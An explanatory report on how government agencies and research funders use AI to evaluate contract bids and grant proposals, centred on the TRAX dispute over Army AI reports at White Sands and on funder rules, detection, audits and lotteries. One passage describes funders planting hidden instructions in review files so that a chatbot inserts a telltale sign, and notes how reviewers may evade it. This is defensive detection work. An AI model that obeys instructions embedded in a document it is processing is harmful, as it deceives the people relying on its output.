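Judges can examine only the written reasons for a decision. They may therefore uphold a well-argued text that an official signed after a quick glance, and overturn a decision that an official considered carefully but explained in two lines. The rule requires independent judgement, but the agency demonstrates it with a document, which a language model can also write.

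### The mistaken weakness at White Sands

TRAX's dispute with the Army shows how this can work in practice. In May 2025 the Army invited bids for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the US military tests weapons and sensors, and received three. Southwest Range Services, which already did the work, won with a price about $29 million higher than TRAX's.

*TRAX International Corporation* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Army rated the two companies. GAO is a congressional watchdog that rules on protests from losing bidders.

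| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
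| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The rubric made the quality criteria together significantly more important than price. It also made management and staffing significantly more important than continuity of operations, which concerned the handover from the old contract to the new one.

The evaluators assigned TRAX one weakness, in continuity of operations, for planning to reassign the existing workforce by mirroring the missile range's organisational structure. TRAX protested that it had mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section of its bid, and had not proposed it in its workforce plan. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake but called the error harmless.

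GAO agreed with the Army and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. To overturn an award, a losing bidder must show both an error and competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. GAO noted that the deciding official had listed the weakness when he compared the bids but had not mentioned it when he explained why Southwest Range's bid was better. His explanation focused on that company's strengths. The weakness also came under the less important of the two criteria.

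The ratings support GAO's conclusion. Without the weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one. But GAO tested for prejudice by examining the deciding official's explanation, and a false criticism in the board's report can lower the official's opinion of a whole bid without appearing in that explanation. The risk is greater if the official knows the bid mainly from the board's report.

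GAO dealt with TRAX's other complaints by reading the bids. TRAX argued that Southwest Range had promised to keep only 97 per cent of the existing staff, although the Army had given it credit for 100 per cent. GAO found that the 97 per cent figure described the start of the company's earlier contract in 2019. TRAX also claimed to have a leaner management structure. GAO compared the two organisation charts and found that several of TRAX's departments reported through a deputy, while Southwest Range's main departments reported directly to the programme manager.

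GAO could settle both points without knowing who or what had drafted the Army's findings. The findings matched the bids, so they would have passed the same check if an AI tool had drafted them. A review like this can show whether a finding is true, but it provides little evidence about whether a person made the judgement.

### TRAX alleges a hallucination

GAO's decision does not discuss AI. In late July, TRAX took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims and argued that the mistaken weakness was a hallucination, a false but plausible statement generated by a language model. The complaint, as quoted by Federal News Network, calls it a "classic AI hallucination" with made-up references to TRAX's bid, which nobody on the evaluation board had checked. TRAX also argued that removing the weakness could have changed the result, given the price difference of $29.4 million.

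The Army said that the deciding official had not used AI to evaluate the bids. According to TRAX, the Army refused to say whether the evaluation board had. TRAX considered this question crucial because it believed the official had simply adopted the board's findings. If he had, and the board had used AI, he could sign a decision that AI had influenced and still truthfully say that he had not used it. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit when Washington Technology asked.

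The mistake itself was weak evidence that the board had used AI. TRAX accepted that its bid contained a reference to mirroring, so the evaluators may have connected a real phrase with the wrong part of the bid. Either a language model or a tired person comparing three long documents can do that.

### The AI reports in the Army's files

The court's ruling, which became public on 22 September 2026, revealed that the Army had run AI on the bids. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that the Army had asked an analyst to test FAST TRACK, an AI platform, for possible use in later competitions. The analyst tested it on the three real bids for White Sands, and it generated an evaluation of each.

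The government at first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of these reports and had found it "not useable". Additional written declarations to the court then showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

The government argued that the reports had played no part in the decision and should be kept out of the administrative record, the file that the court uses to review a decision. The court ruled that the test was whether officials had considered the reports, even if officials then rejected them. It found that the reports belonged in the record because they assessed the actual bids, had probably been available during the evaluation, and had reached people carrying it out.

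The description of the exercise as a failed test looked doubtful once the parties could compare the texts. Several passages in the Army's official evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI report on that bidder. The government claimed that the analyst had produced the reports only after the board had finished. The court thought this unlikely because the overlap suggested that the AI text may have informed the board's work.

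This is strong evidence that people sign machine-written findings, but it doesn't show whether they had judged the bid. An evaluator who read the bid and agreed with the AI report could copy its wording to save time, and the file would contain the same sentences as if she had copied them without opening the bid.

TRAX still lost. The AI reports overlapped very little with the official evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range. TRAX could not trace any error in the challenged findings to AI or explain why AI use alone would make them unreliable. The court held that "more is needed", as National Law Review reports, and refused to let possible AI use reduce its deference to the Army's findings.

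The hallucination claim remains unproven, and the disclosed reports make it less likely. If the board had copied the weakness from FAST TRACK, the weakness should have appeared in that tool's report on TRAX, and the company would have had its proof. A board member might have used another chatbot, but that is speculation. The evaluation that did contain apparent AI text was of a different bidder, not the company suing.

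Before the ruling, Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now had to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced. The court instead required TRAX to connect AI use with an error. Rushing also expected the case to test how much AI material a contractor could force the government to hand over, and TRAX did obtain the reports.

The government's account of its AI use has since caused further trouble. On 5 October the court ordered more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned. The order, which is not itself a penalty, concerned factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate contract proposals,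 a description that closely matches the TRAX dispute.

### More paper, less to defend

Tillipman argues that AI can make the official record longer but harder to defend. Procurement law encourages detailed narratives, comparison tables and ratings, and AI tools can generate as many of them as an agency wants. If officials treat this output as the judgement itself, the file will look thorough even though nobody has decided which differences between the bids matter. The agency then can't explain its ratings when a losing bidder protests.

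Agencies have good reason to want longer files. In January 2026, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation in enough detail for the court to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*). An agency that loses such a case will want to explain more in its next evaluation, and an AI tool is the easiest way to add pages.

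Tillipman believes two features of AI tools make the problem worse. Officials can't see how a model weighs the contents of a bid, and few would have the expertise to interpret it if they could. The supplier also controls the tool's design and training data, and the licence often restricts access to documentation and logs. An agency might therefore be unable to reconstruct an evaluation even if it hired experts.

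One reply is that officials have always relied on evaluations they did not carry out. At White Sands, a board assessed the bids and the deciding official worked from its report. Nobody expects him to know what each evaluator was thinking, and courts require a rational written explanation but do not require a full account of how people reached it. On this view, an AI report is one more analysis that the official did not prepare.

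Tillipman accepts that agencies have always worked this way, but answers that an official can question a human evaluator, ask what an ambiguous sentence means, and send back a conclusion that doesn't fit the rubric. If the finding ends up in court, the evaluator can explain it. An agency may have neither the technical ability nor the contractual right to examine an AI tool in the same way.

An official can ask either a human evaluator or a language model to justify a rating. The model will give a fluent answer within seconds, but that answer is newly generated text and need not explain the original rating. People also forget their reasons and invent new ones afterwards, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. But an evaluator can face consequences for giving a false explanation, which gives the official some reason to trust what she says.

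The White Sands case provides some support for both sides. The government's first account of who had seen the AI reports was incomplete, so having people to ask did not guarantee a true answer. But people also supplied the second account that corrected it, and the court could not have learned from FAST TRACK who had read its reports.

The reply works best for findings that someone can check against the bid, such as how many departments report to a deputy. An agency can defend those by pointing to the page, whether a person or a model found them. Tillipman's argument is more convincing for the final tradeoff. The Army could not look up in either bid whether Southwest Range's advantages were worth another $29.4 million. Someone had to decide how much the Army valued a smoother handover and a more streamlined management structure. A model could write a persuasive paragraph in favour of either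 company, so the paragraph alone is poor evidence that an official made the choice.

Her concern therefore depends heavily on what the official does with the AI report. She recognises that tools can help evaluators organise long records and notice tradeoffs they would have missed. She also accepts that an official who independently documents the comparison and ties it to the published criteria would largely solve the problem. But she worries that people under severe time pressure won't do this. The near-identical passages at White Sands are consistent with this claim about behaviour, but they come from one competition.

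### When nobody keeps the output

TRAX could compare the AI reports with the official evaluation only because the reports still existed. Other losing bidders may not have that chance. According to Burr & Forman, the Special Operations Command notice that warned bidders about AI described the tool as "an output-only system" whose report data "is not saved". Deleting the reports may protect bidders' confidential information, but it also prevents anyone from later checking whether an evaluator copied a false statement from one.

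The TRAX ruling may not change this. It concerns AI reports that officials considered during an evaluation, and National Law Review cautions that the ruling does not require agencies to preserve every AI-generated analysis. An agency may have to hand over the reports it keeps, but may have nothing to produce if its tool deletes them automatically. The ruling could therefore discourage agencies from keeping AI output unless another rule requires it. Lawyers already expect disputes over whether agencies should have saved prompts and summaries.

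Salient CRGT, another contractor, got less far than TRAX with its claim that a defence agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it in a decision dated 5 January 2026. Burr & Forman infers that the company lacked the information to support its claim. That is plausible, but a company can drop an argument for other reasons, including that it was wrong. The dismissal therefore doesn't establish whether the agency used AI.

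Shadow AI is harder still to prove, because an official who privately pastes a bid into a chatbot may leave no trace in the contract file. An article in National Law Review advises losing bidders to look for clues in the debriefing, where the agency explains its decision. These include descriptions that don't match the bid, criticisms based on criteria not in the rubric, sudden changes of style, and stock phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail".

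The first two clues are useful whether or not AI was involved, since a company can protest against a false statement or an unpublished criterion without proving where it came from. Stock phrases are much weaker evidence of AI use, because officials were reusing them long before chatbots existed. Suppose evaluators used AI in 20 of 100 competitions, and stock phrases appear in 60 per cent of the AI-assisted evaluations and 30 per cent of the others. Such phrases would then appear in 12 AI-assisted evaluations and 24 ordinary ones, so a bidder who took them as a sign of AI would be right only one time in three.

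Bidders can also ask agencies directly about their use of AI. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that he expects contractors to press for disclosure and agencies to reveal "a little bit, but not a lot". An agency can answer a general question about AI without disclosing every relevant use. The Army could deny that its deciding official had used AI even though AI-generated reports on all three bids existed. After the TRAX ruling, National Law Review suggests asking whether anyone generated AI reports on the specific proposals, when, and who received them.

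## What rules and safeguards keep human judgement in the process?

Most large research funders let applicants use AI but forbid reviewers from using it to judge proposals. Public buyers have fewer rules, and those mostly concern bidders. A ban on reviewers using AI doesn't stop an organisation from running an AI evaluator itself.

A British funding call exposed this gap in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that CRANE, which ran the UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE promised to reassess every application after a backlash.

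If CRANE's tool agreed with human reviewers only as well as Gemma did in the UKRI test, using it to reject half of 1,000 applications would remove about 70 of the 200 that reviewers would have ranked highest.

### Rules for research grants

NIH banned AI from peer review in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) and added rules for applicants two years later. NSF (2023) covered reviewers and applicants in one notice. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU, instructs its reviewers in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) and sets out its position on applicants in a statement last updated in March 2026 (ERC, 2023). *The Growing Tide of AI in UK Grant Proposals*, an article on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, summarises a joint statement signed by UKRI, Wellcome and other British funders.

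| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | May use AI for limited help, but NIH won't treat text "substantially developed by AI" as original | May not use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques |
| NSF | Should preferably disclose AI use, and must answer for accuracy | May not upload proposals to tools NSF hasn't approved |
| ERC | May use AI, but keep sole responsibility as authors | May not use AI to summarise or assess a proposal |
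| UKRI (joint statement) | May use AI if they disclose it | May not use generative AI |

NIH and NSF justify their limits on reviewers' use of AI mainly by confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an application into a public chatbot can't know where the text will end up, and NSF treats anything uploaded to a tool outside its firewall as public. This argument is no longer convincing once a funder has a secure tool. NSF could allow such a tool under its current wording, which bans only tools it has not approved.

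The ERC has a further reason for restricting AI, which it calls non-delegation. Reviewers must understand and judge the proposal themselves. They may not use a model to summarise a proposal, even if it runs on their own computer and no data leave the machine. They also may not ask AI for a first draft of a review, or whether a finished review misses anything important. They may use AI to polish their language, and a secure tool to expand their bullet points into paragraphs, as long as it adds no new judgement.

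The ban on checking for missing points could deprive the ERC of some useful criticism. Sandström and Thelwall describe how ICLR reviewers received AI suggestions after finishing their initial reviews. Of those who accepted the feedback, 27 per cent changed their reviews. Some changes may have made the reviews worse, but the reviewers had at least formed a view before they saw the AI's suggestions.

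NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) has since added a penalty by counting fabrication, falsification or plagiarism as misconduct even if someone commits it through an AI tool, including while reviewing. The notice also sets the minimum number of reviewers at two and lets NSF staff do the reviewing. If a proposal gets only two reviews, one pasted from a chatbot could be half of the evidence.

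NIH is the strictest of the four towards applicants. If it discovers after an award that AI substantially developed the application, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. Its notice doesn't define "substantially", so a researcher who drafts every paragraph with a model and then rewrites half of them can't tell whether her application breaks the rule.

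The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in US health research, now requires researchers to disclose the AI tools they used to prepare grant applications, according to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*. Disclosing the tools doesn't protect researchers from a misconduct finding. An applicant who reports heavy AI drafting may therefore give NIH a reason to disregard her application, while one who hides it only has to get past a detector. The ERC avoids this problem by holding applicants responsible for the whole text, whether AI or another person helped write it.

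### Rules for public contracts

The UK government's March 2024 policy note on AI in procurement, PPN 02/24, allows suppliers to write bids with AI. Beriro explains in *AI and procurement* that buyers may ask whether a supplier used AI, but they should not score the answer or use it in any other way. The government reissued the note as PPN 017 in February 2025, when new procurement legislation took effect.

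Beriro, a procurement lawyer at Browne Jacobson, advises public buyers not to automate evaluation without legal support and strong in-house AI expertise. Buyers have to explain each score, and a losing bidder can more easily challenge a decision the buyer can't explain. She also warns that bidders who give the same tender documents to similar tools may submit nearly identical answers. Evaluators would then need a scoring method that could separate bids on small differences.

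A procurement innovation team at the US Department of Commerce offers agencies a model clause in its *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*. The clause requires bidders to name the AI tools they used, describe how much the tools contributed and explain what checks people made. An agency may disqualify a bidder who doesn't comply. The team describes the document as an idea, not formal policy, and knows of no governmentwide rule on the subject.

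Under the British note, a buyer learns about AI use but can't hold it against the bidder, so bidders have little reason to lie. An American agency that adopts the clause may consider the risks of AI-assisted content, which gives bidders a reason to understate their use. The clause doesn't require the agency to describe its own AI tools. The main constraint on officials' use of AI is still the requirement that the person making the award exercise independent judgement.

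### What EU law covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if

- the decision concerns an individual,
- software made it without meaningful human involvement, and
- it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

Exceptions apply, for example, where a law authorises the decision or the person explicitly consents. Even then, safeguards are required. In the case of consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. A separate regulation sets nearly the same rule for the EU's own institutions, including the ERC.

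A researcher who applies for a personal fellowship could plausibly rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if software alone rejected her. A company that loses a tender could not, because the GDPR protects living people, not organisations. Many grants fall between these cases because the university is formally the applicant, but the application names a lead researcher and describes her career. She might argue that the rejection was also a decision about her.

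The rule can still apply to a decision that a person has signed. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if lenders drew heavily on it. A funder whose staff nearly always follow an AI score could face the same argument. The "la Caixa" Foundation is in a stronger position because its reviewers often overrule the filter.

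The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI used for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment and access to essential public benefits, but the list doesn't include scoring research grants or companies' bids. A losing bidder would instead rely on procurement law, which requires public buyers to treat bidders equally and give reasons. So EU law on automated decisions mostly doesn't cover contracts between organisations, and it covers research funding only when the decision is really about a person.

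### Can funders enforce a ban?

ERC president Maria Leptin called a ban on AI-written proposals "unpoliceable", according to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024). RoRI reports that Rees and Wilsdon also think clamping down on applicants would probably be impossible to enforce. NIH says it will use the latest detection technology.

A detector's value depends on its error rates and on how many applicants break the rule. Suppose a funder receives 35,000 applications, AI substantially developed 10 per cent of them, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those. The detector then correctly flags 2,800 applications. The number it wrongly flags depends on its false-positive rate.

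| False-positive rate | Innocent applications flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 1% |
| 1% | 315 | 10% |
| 5% | 1,575 | 36% |

NeurIPS cites a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for detecting AI-written text. If that rate held for grant applications, a flag would be a good reason to ask questions. But the rate might be higher, because applicants reuse standard descriptions of laboratories and risks that can look machine-written. If it were 5 per cent, a funder that punished people for a flag alone would wrongly punish more than 1,500 applicants.

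Even a perfect detector of AI-written text can't establish whether the ideas are the applicant's own, which is what NIH wants to know. It would flag a researcher who had a model write up her own idea, and miss one who took the idea from a chatbot and wrote the proposal herself.

Funders can get stronger evidence that a reviewer used a chatbot from hidden instructions than from a style detector. The instructions, placed in the file under review, tell a chatbot to insert a telltale sign in its review, which a human reviewer has no reason to do. This method led ICML to reject 497 papers in 2026. However, it catches only reviewers who give the whole file to a chatbot and then fail to notice the sign, so one who pastes in selected paragraphs may escape.

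ICML also had an effective penalty, because reviewers at such conferences often have their own papers in the competition. A funder's outside reviewers usually have no application at stake and can stop reviewing. UKRI would struggle to replace them, because reviewers turn down nine out of ten of its requests, according to a personal communication that Sandström and Thelwall cite.

The Australian Research Council requires reviewers to be open about their AI use if asked, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. If the council suspects improper use, it may remove the review, and it may impose further penalties after an investigation. Removing a review is a proportionate response to suspicion, because the applicant gets a fairer assessment and nobody has to prove misconduct first, but the council then has to find another reviewer.

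In distributed peer review, applicants review one another's proposals, so a funder could reject the application of anyone who secretly used AI to review, a penalty like ICML's. The supply of reviewers also grows with the number of applications. UKRI plans to use the method more for competitions with many applicants, after trials that it calls promising. But applicants would have a reason to mark down their rivals, and busy applicants would have a reason to hand the extra work to a chatbot.

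### How the "la Caixa" filter works

The "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI in triage but does not let it reject proposals on its own. When all three of its models put a proposal in the bottom class, two experts read it quickly, and the foundation rejects it only if both consider it weak. Three experts then assess each remaining proposal in detail.

Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a news story, reports that the models flagged 122 of 714 applications in 2025, or 17 per cent. In 2023, the first live round, they flagged 20 per cent.

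Sandström and Thelwall describe the resulting reduction in reviews as small. In 2023, the experts confirmed the removal of 63 of the 493 proposals. At three detailed reviews per proposal, that saved 189 of 1,479 reviews, or 13 per cent. But two experts had to read each of the 98 flagged proposals, which added 196 quick readings. If a quick reading takes a quarter as long as a detailed review, the net saving falls to about 9 per cent. If it takes just as long, the filter creates slightly more work than it saves.

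The design protects well against one kind of error, in which the models flag a good proposal because it looks unusual. Suppose each of the two experts would recognise such a proposal as good 70 per cent of the time. Both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but this could rise to 30 per cent if they tend to miss the same proposals.

The experts' judgements probably aren't fully independent of the models'. The models were trained on past reviewers' scores, so a proposal that they score too low may also appeal less to current experts. Experts who receive only flagged proposals also know that the models put those proposals in the bottom class, which may influence even experts who often overrule the filter.

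The design relies on the full review alone to catch weak proposals that the models overrate. These proposals take up reviewers' time but seldom cost money.

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, cites evidence from a national funding programme in India that automated screening can exclude promising proposals before an expert sees them. It also notes that the decisive choices in a competition are often about proposals in the middle of the ranking. A filter that removes only the lowest-ranked proposals therefore leaves the hardest choices to people, but one that cuts half of the applications, as CRANE's did, also removes many from the middle.

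NSF plans to try something similar to the foundation's rule that one doubtful expert can save a proposal. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announces experiments with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that a panel seeking consensus might reject. This could save unconventional work that human or AI evaluators would otherwise turn down. It also makes favouritism easier, because the reviewer no longer has to persuade anyone else.

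In another design, people assess the proposals before they see the AI's reports. Stanford Impact Labs ran its normal selection and showed decision-makers the AI reports shortly before they finished the shortlist. The reports matched many of the human assessments and included points about marginal proposals that people had missed. This arrangement doesn't reduce the amount of reading, so it is more useful to an organisation that wants better decisions than to one that has too many applications.

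### Caps and shorter forms

A cap on applications limits how many each person can submit, but NIH's experience suggests that it does little to slow overall growth. NIH's limit of six applications a year per lead researcher took effect in September 2025. NIH then reviewed a record 33,640 applications for a single round in May 2026. By September it had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with the deadlines for small-business grants still to come, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

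The cap may have kept the total from rising further. But a cap at that level limits only the few people who apply very often, so the total can still grow if ten thousand people each submit one more application.

NIH review panels normally discuss about half of the applications, but for January they will discuss 30 to 35 per cent. With 35,000 applications, that means at most about 12,250 discussions instead of 17,500. Applications in the middle third can still win funding without being discussed. The change reduces human judgement in the process, even though NIH bans AI from peer review.

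The ERC announced stricter limits on reapplying on 16 April 2026 and dropped most of them 13 days later after researchers protested (ERC, 2026). Its older rules for the main grants remain. A researcher whose application got the lowest grade, C, in the first stage in 2025 can't apply again until the 2028 competition at the earliest, while one who got a B in 2026 must sit out one year. These limits reduce the number of weak applications, but they also make a wrong rejection more harmful. If a funder with such a rule adopted an AI evaluator, one bad score from it could exclude a researcher for two years.

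UKRI plans to manage demand in partnership with research organisations, which could mean that each university decides which applications to send. This would shift some of the selection work from the funder's reviewers to the universities. If a university used an AI evaluator to choose, the rejected proposals would never reach the funder, and no outsider could check them.

Shorter forms leave less to read but also make applying easier. Stone says NSF is expanding schemes whose applications are only a few pages long. The US Department of Commerce team found that short first rounds in procurement had led to an overwhelming increase in weak bids, because companies could submit something quickly just to be included. The team cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies saw 40 per cent more proposals, nearly 90 per cent of them non-compliant, but the figures appear to come from a company that sells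 help with proposals.

A short form can still save time overall. If a form takes half as long to read and attracts 57 per cent more applications, total reading time falls by about a fifth. If the number of applications more than doubles, the saving disappears.

Combining a short form with a cap on submissions limits that risk. In one NSF competition, where awards can reach $50 million a year, each organisation may submit at most two eight-page proposals, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. A limit per organisation is suitable when few organisations could do the research, but a large university with hundreds of eligible researchers would need an internal competition to choose which proposals to submit.

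### Interviews, track records and lotteries

An interview tests whether applicants understand what they have submitted. A chemist who let a model choose her methods may struggle to explain why she rejected the alternatives. UKRI plans to use in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards. The US Department of Commerce team suggests interviewing bidders by phone about the experience they describe in writing.

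Interviews are practical for a shortlist but not for a whole competition. Three interviewers who spend half an hour with each applicant would need 1,500 hours between them for 1,000 applicants, but only 90 for a shortlist of 60. An interview therefore can't help a good applicant whom an AI evaluator has already rejected. Interviews also favour confident speakers, so people who benefited from AI help with written English could lose that benefit.

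Applicants can also use AI during a remote interview. SBRI Healthcare, a British funder of medical innovation, bans this in its *Acceptable use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026), but promises that applicants who disclose using AI to draft their applications will not lose marks. The interview ban is much easier to enforce in person, but meeting in person adds travel costs.

An applicant's track record is harder to fake than the prose in a proposal. Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders use AI to check whether the record is consistent with the claims in the application, for example whether someone who promises a clinical trial has ever run one. This check is most useful for finding unsupported claims. If funders used the record to rank applicants, they would favour those who had already won grants, and RoRI notes the particular risk to early-career researchers and emerging fields.

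Partial lotteries reduce the reward for gaming. Suppose a funder has 1,000 applications and 200 awards. Reviewers pick 100 clear winners and reject 500 clear failures, and the funder draws the other 100 winners at random from the remaining 400. Each of those 400 has a 25 per cent chance, so polishing a proposal enough to lift it from 300th place to 200th does not improve its chance of an award.

The lottery is cheap to run, and it reflects how poorly reviewers can distinguish proposals of similar quality. But someone still has to judge who enters the draw, and applicants can game that decision. Applicants can also improve their odds by submitting several acceptable proposals, so a funder would probably need to cap the number per applicant. The strongest objection is that the lottery discards any real information in the middle of the ranking. The applicant ranked 101st, for example, would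 have won under the old rules but now has only one chance in four.

Funders can also use evaluators from several model families at little cost. But different models share many errors, so a funder would learn more from one human reading than from a fourth model.

### Checking the rejections

Saved logs make later checks possible, as the TRAX case showed. A useful log would record the model's version, its instructions, the proposal text it received, every score it produced, and who saw the results and when. Storing this costs little, but the logs contain confidential proposals and need the same protection as the proposals themselves. Logs alone don't reveal wrong rejections, so somebody also has to read the rejected proposals.

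Experts who check the AI's rejections should not know its verdict. A funder could mix rejected proposals with an equal number that passed and give them to experts without saying which were which. If the experts wanted to reinstate 30 per cent of the rejected proposals when they knew the AI's verdict and 45 per cent when they didn't, the difference would show how much the verdict had influenced them. Doing this for the 98 proposals that "la Caixa" flagged in 2023 would have doubled the quick readings from 196 to 392 and reduced the saving.

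A random audit is cheaper in a large competition. If a share p of rejections is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one wrong rejection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of cases contain an error, a random sample of 59 has a just over 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. Rarer errors need larger samples to give the same chance.

| Share of rejections that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
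|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The sample size needed barely depends on how many proposals the funder rejected, unless that number is small. "la Caixa" removed 63 proposals in 2023, and a sample of 40 would have been enough to catch at least one wrong removal if there had been three.

If a funder's AI evaluator rejects 200 proposals that would each have received three four-hour reviews, the funder saves 2,400 hours. Auditing 59 of those rejections with full reviews takes 708 hours, or 30 per cent of the time saved. If the evaluator rejects 2,000 proposals, the same audit takes only 3 per cent. Small funders therefore have the weakest case for automated rejection, because a proper audit uses up much of the time they save.

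The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong rejection they read. If they recognise only half, 59 proposals give a 78 per cent chance of finding one, and the funder needs 119 to get back to 95 per cent. Auditors can also mistake a correct rejection for a wrong one, because reviewers disagree so much that a second group will like some proposals that the evaluator was right to reject. The funder can estimate how often this happens by also sending a second group some proposals that people rejected.

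If a check of 59 rejections finds no errors, that is good evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all rejections are wrong. But in a competition with 1,000 rejections, almost 50 good proposals could still have been rejected.

Applicants benefit if auditors read the sample before the panel meets, because any proposal they reinstate can still compete for money. UKRI's planned trial uses past applications, so it can't help anyone who lost, but it puts nobody at risk, and UKRI already has human reviews of most of those applications to compare with the AI's conclusions. UKRI will feel pressure to move faster than this. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that UKRI's chief executive told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target for cutting processing times.
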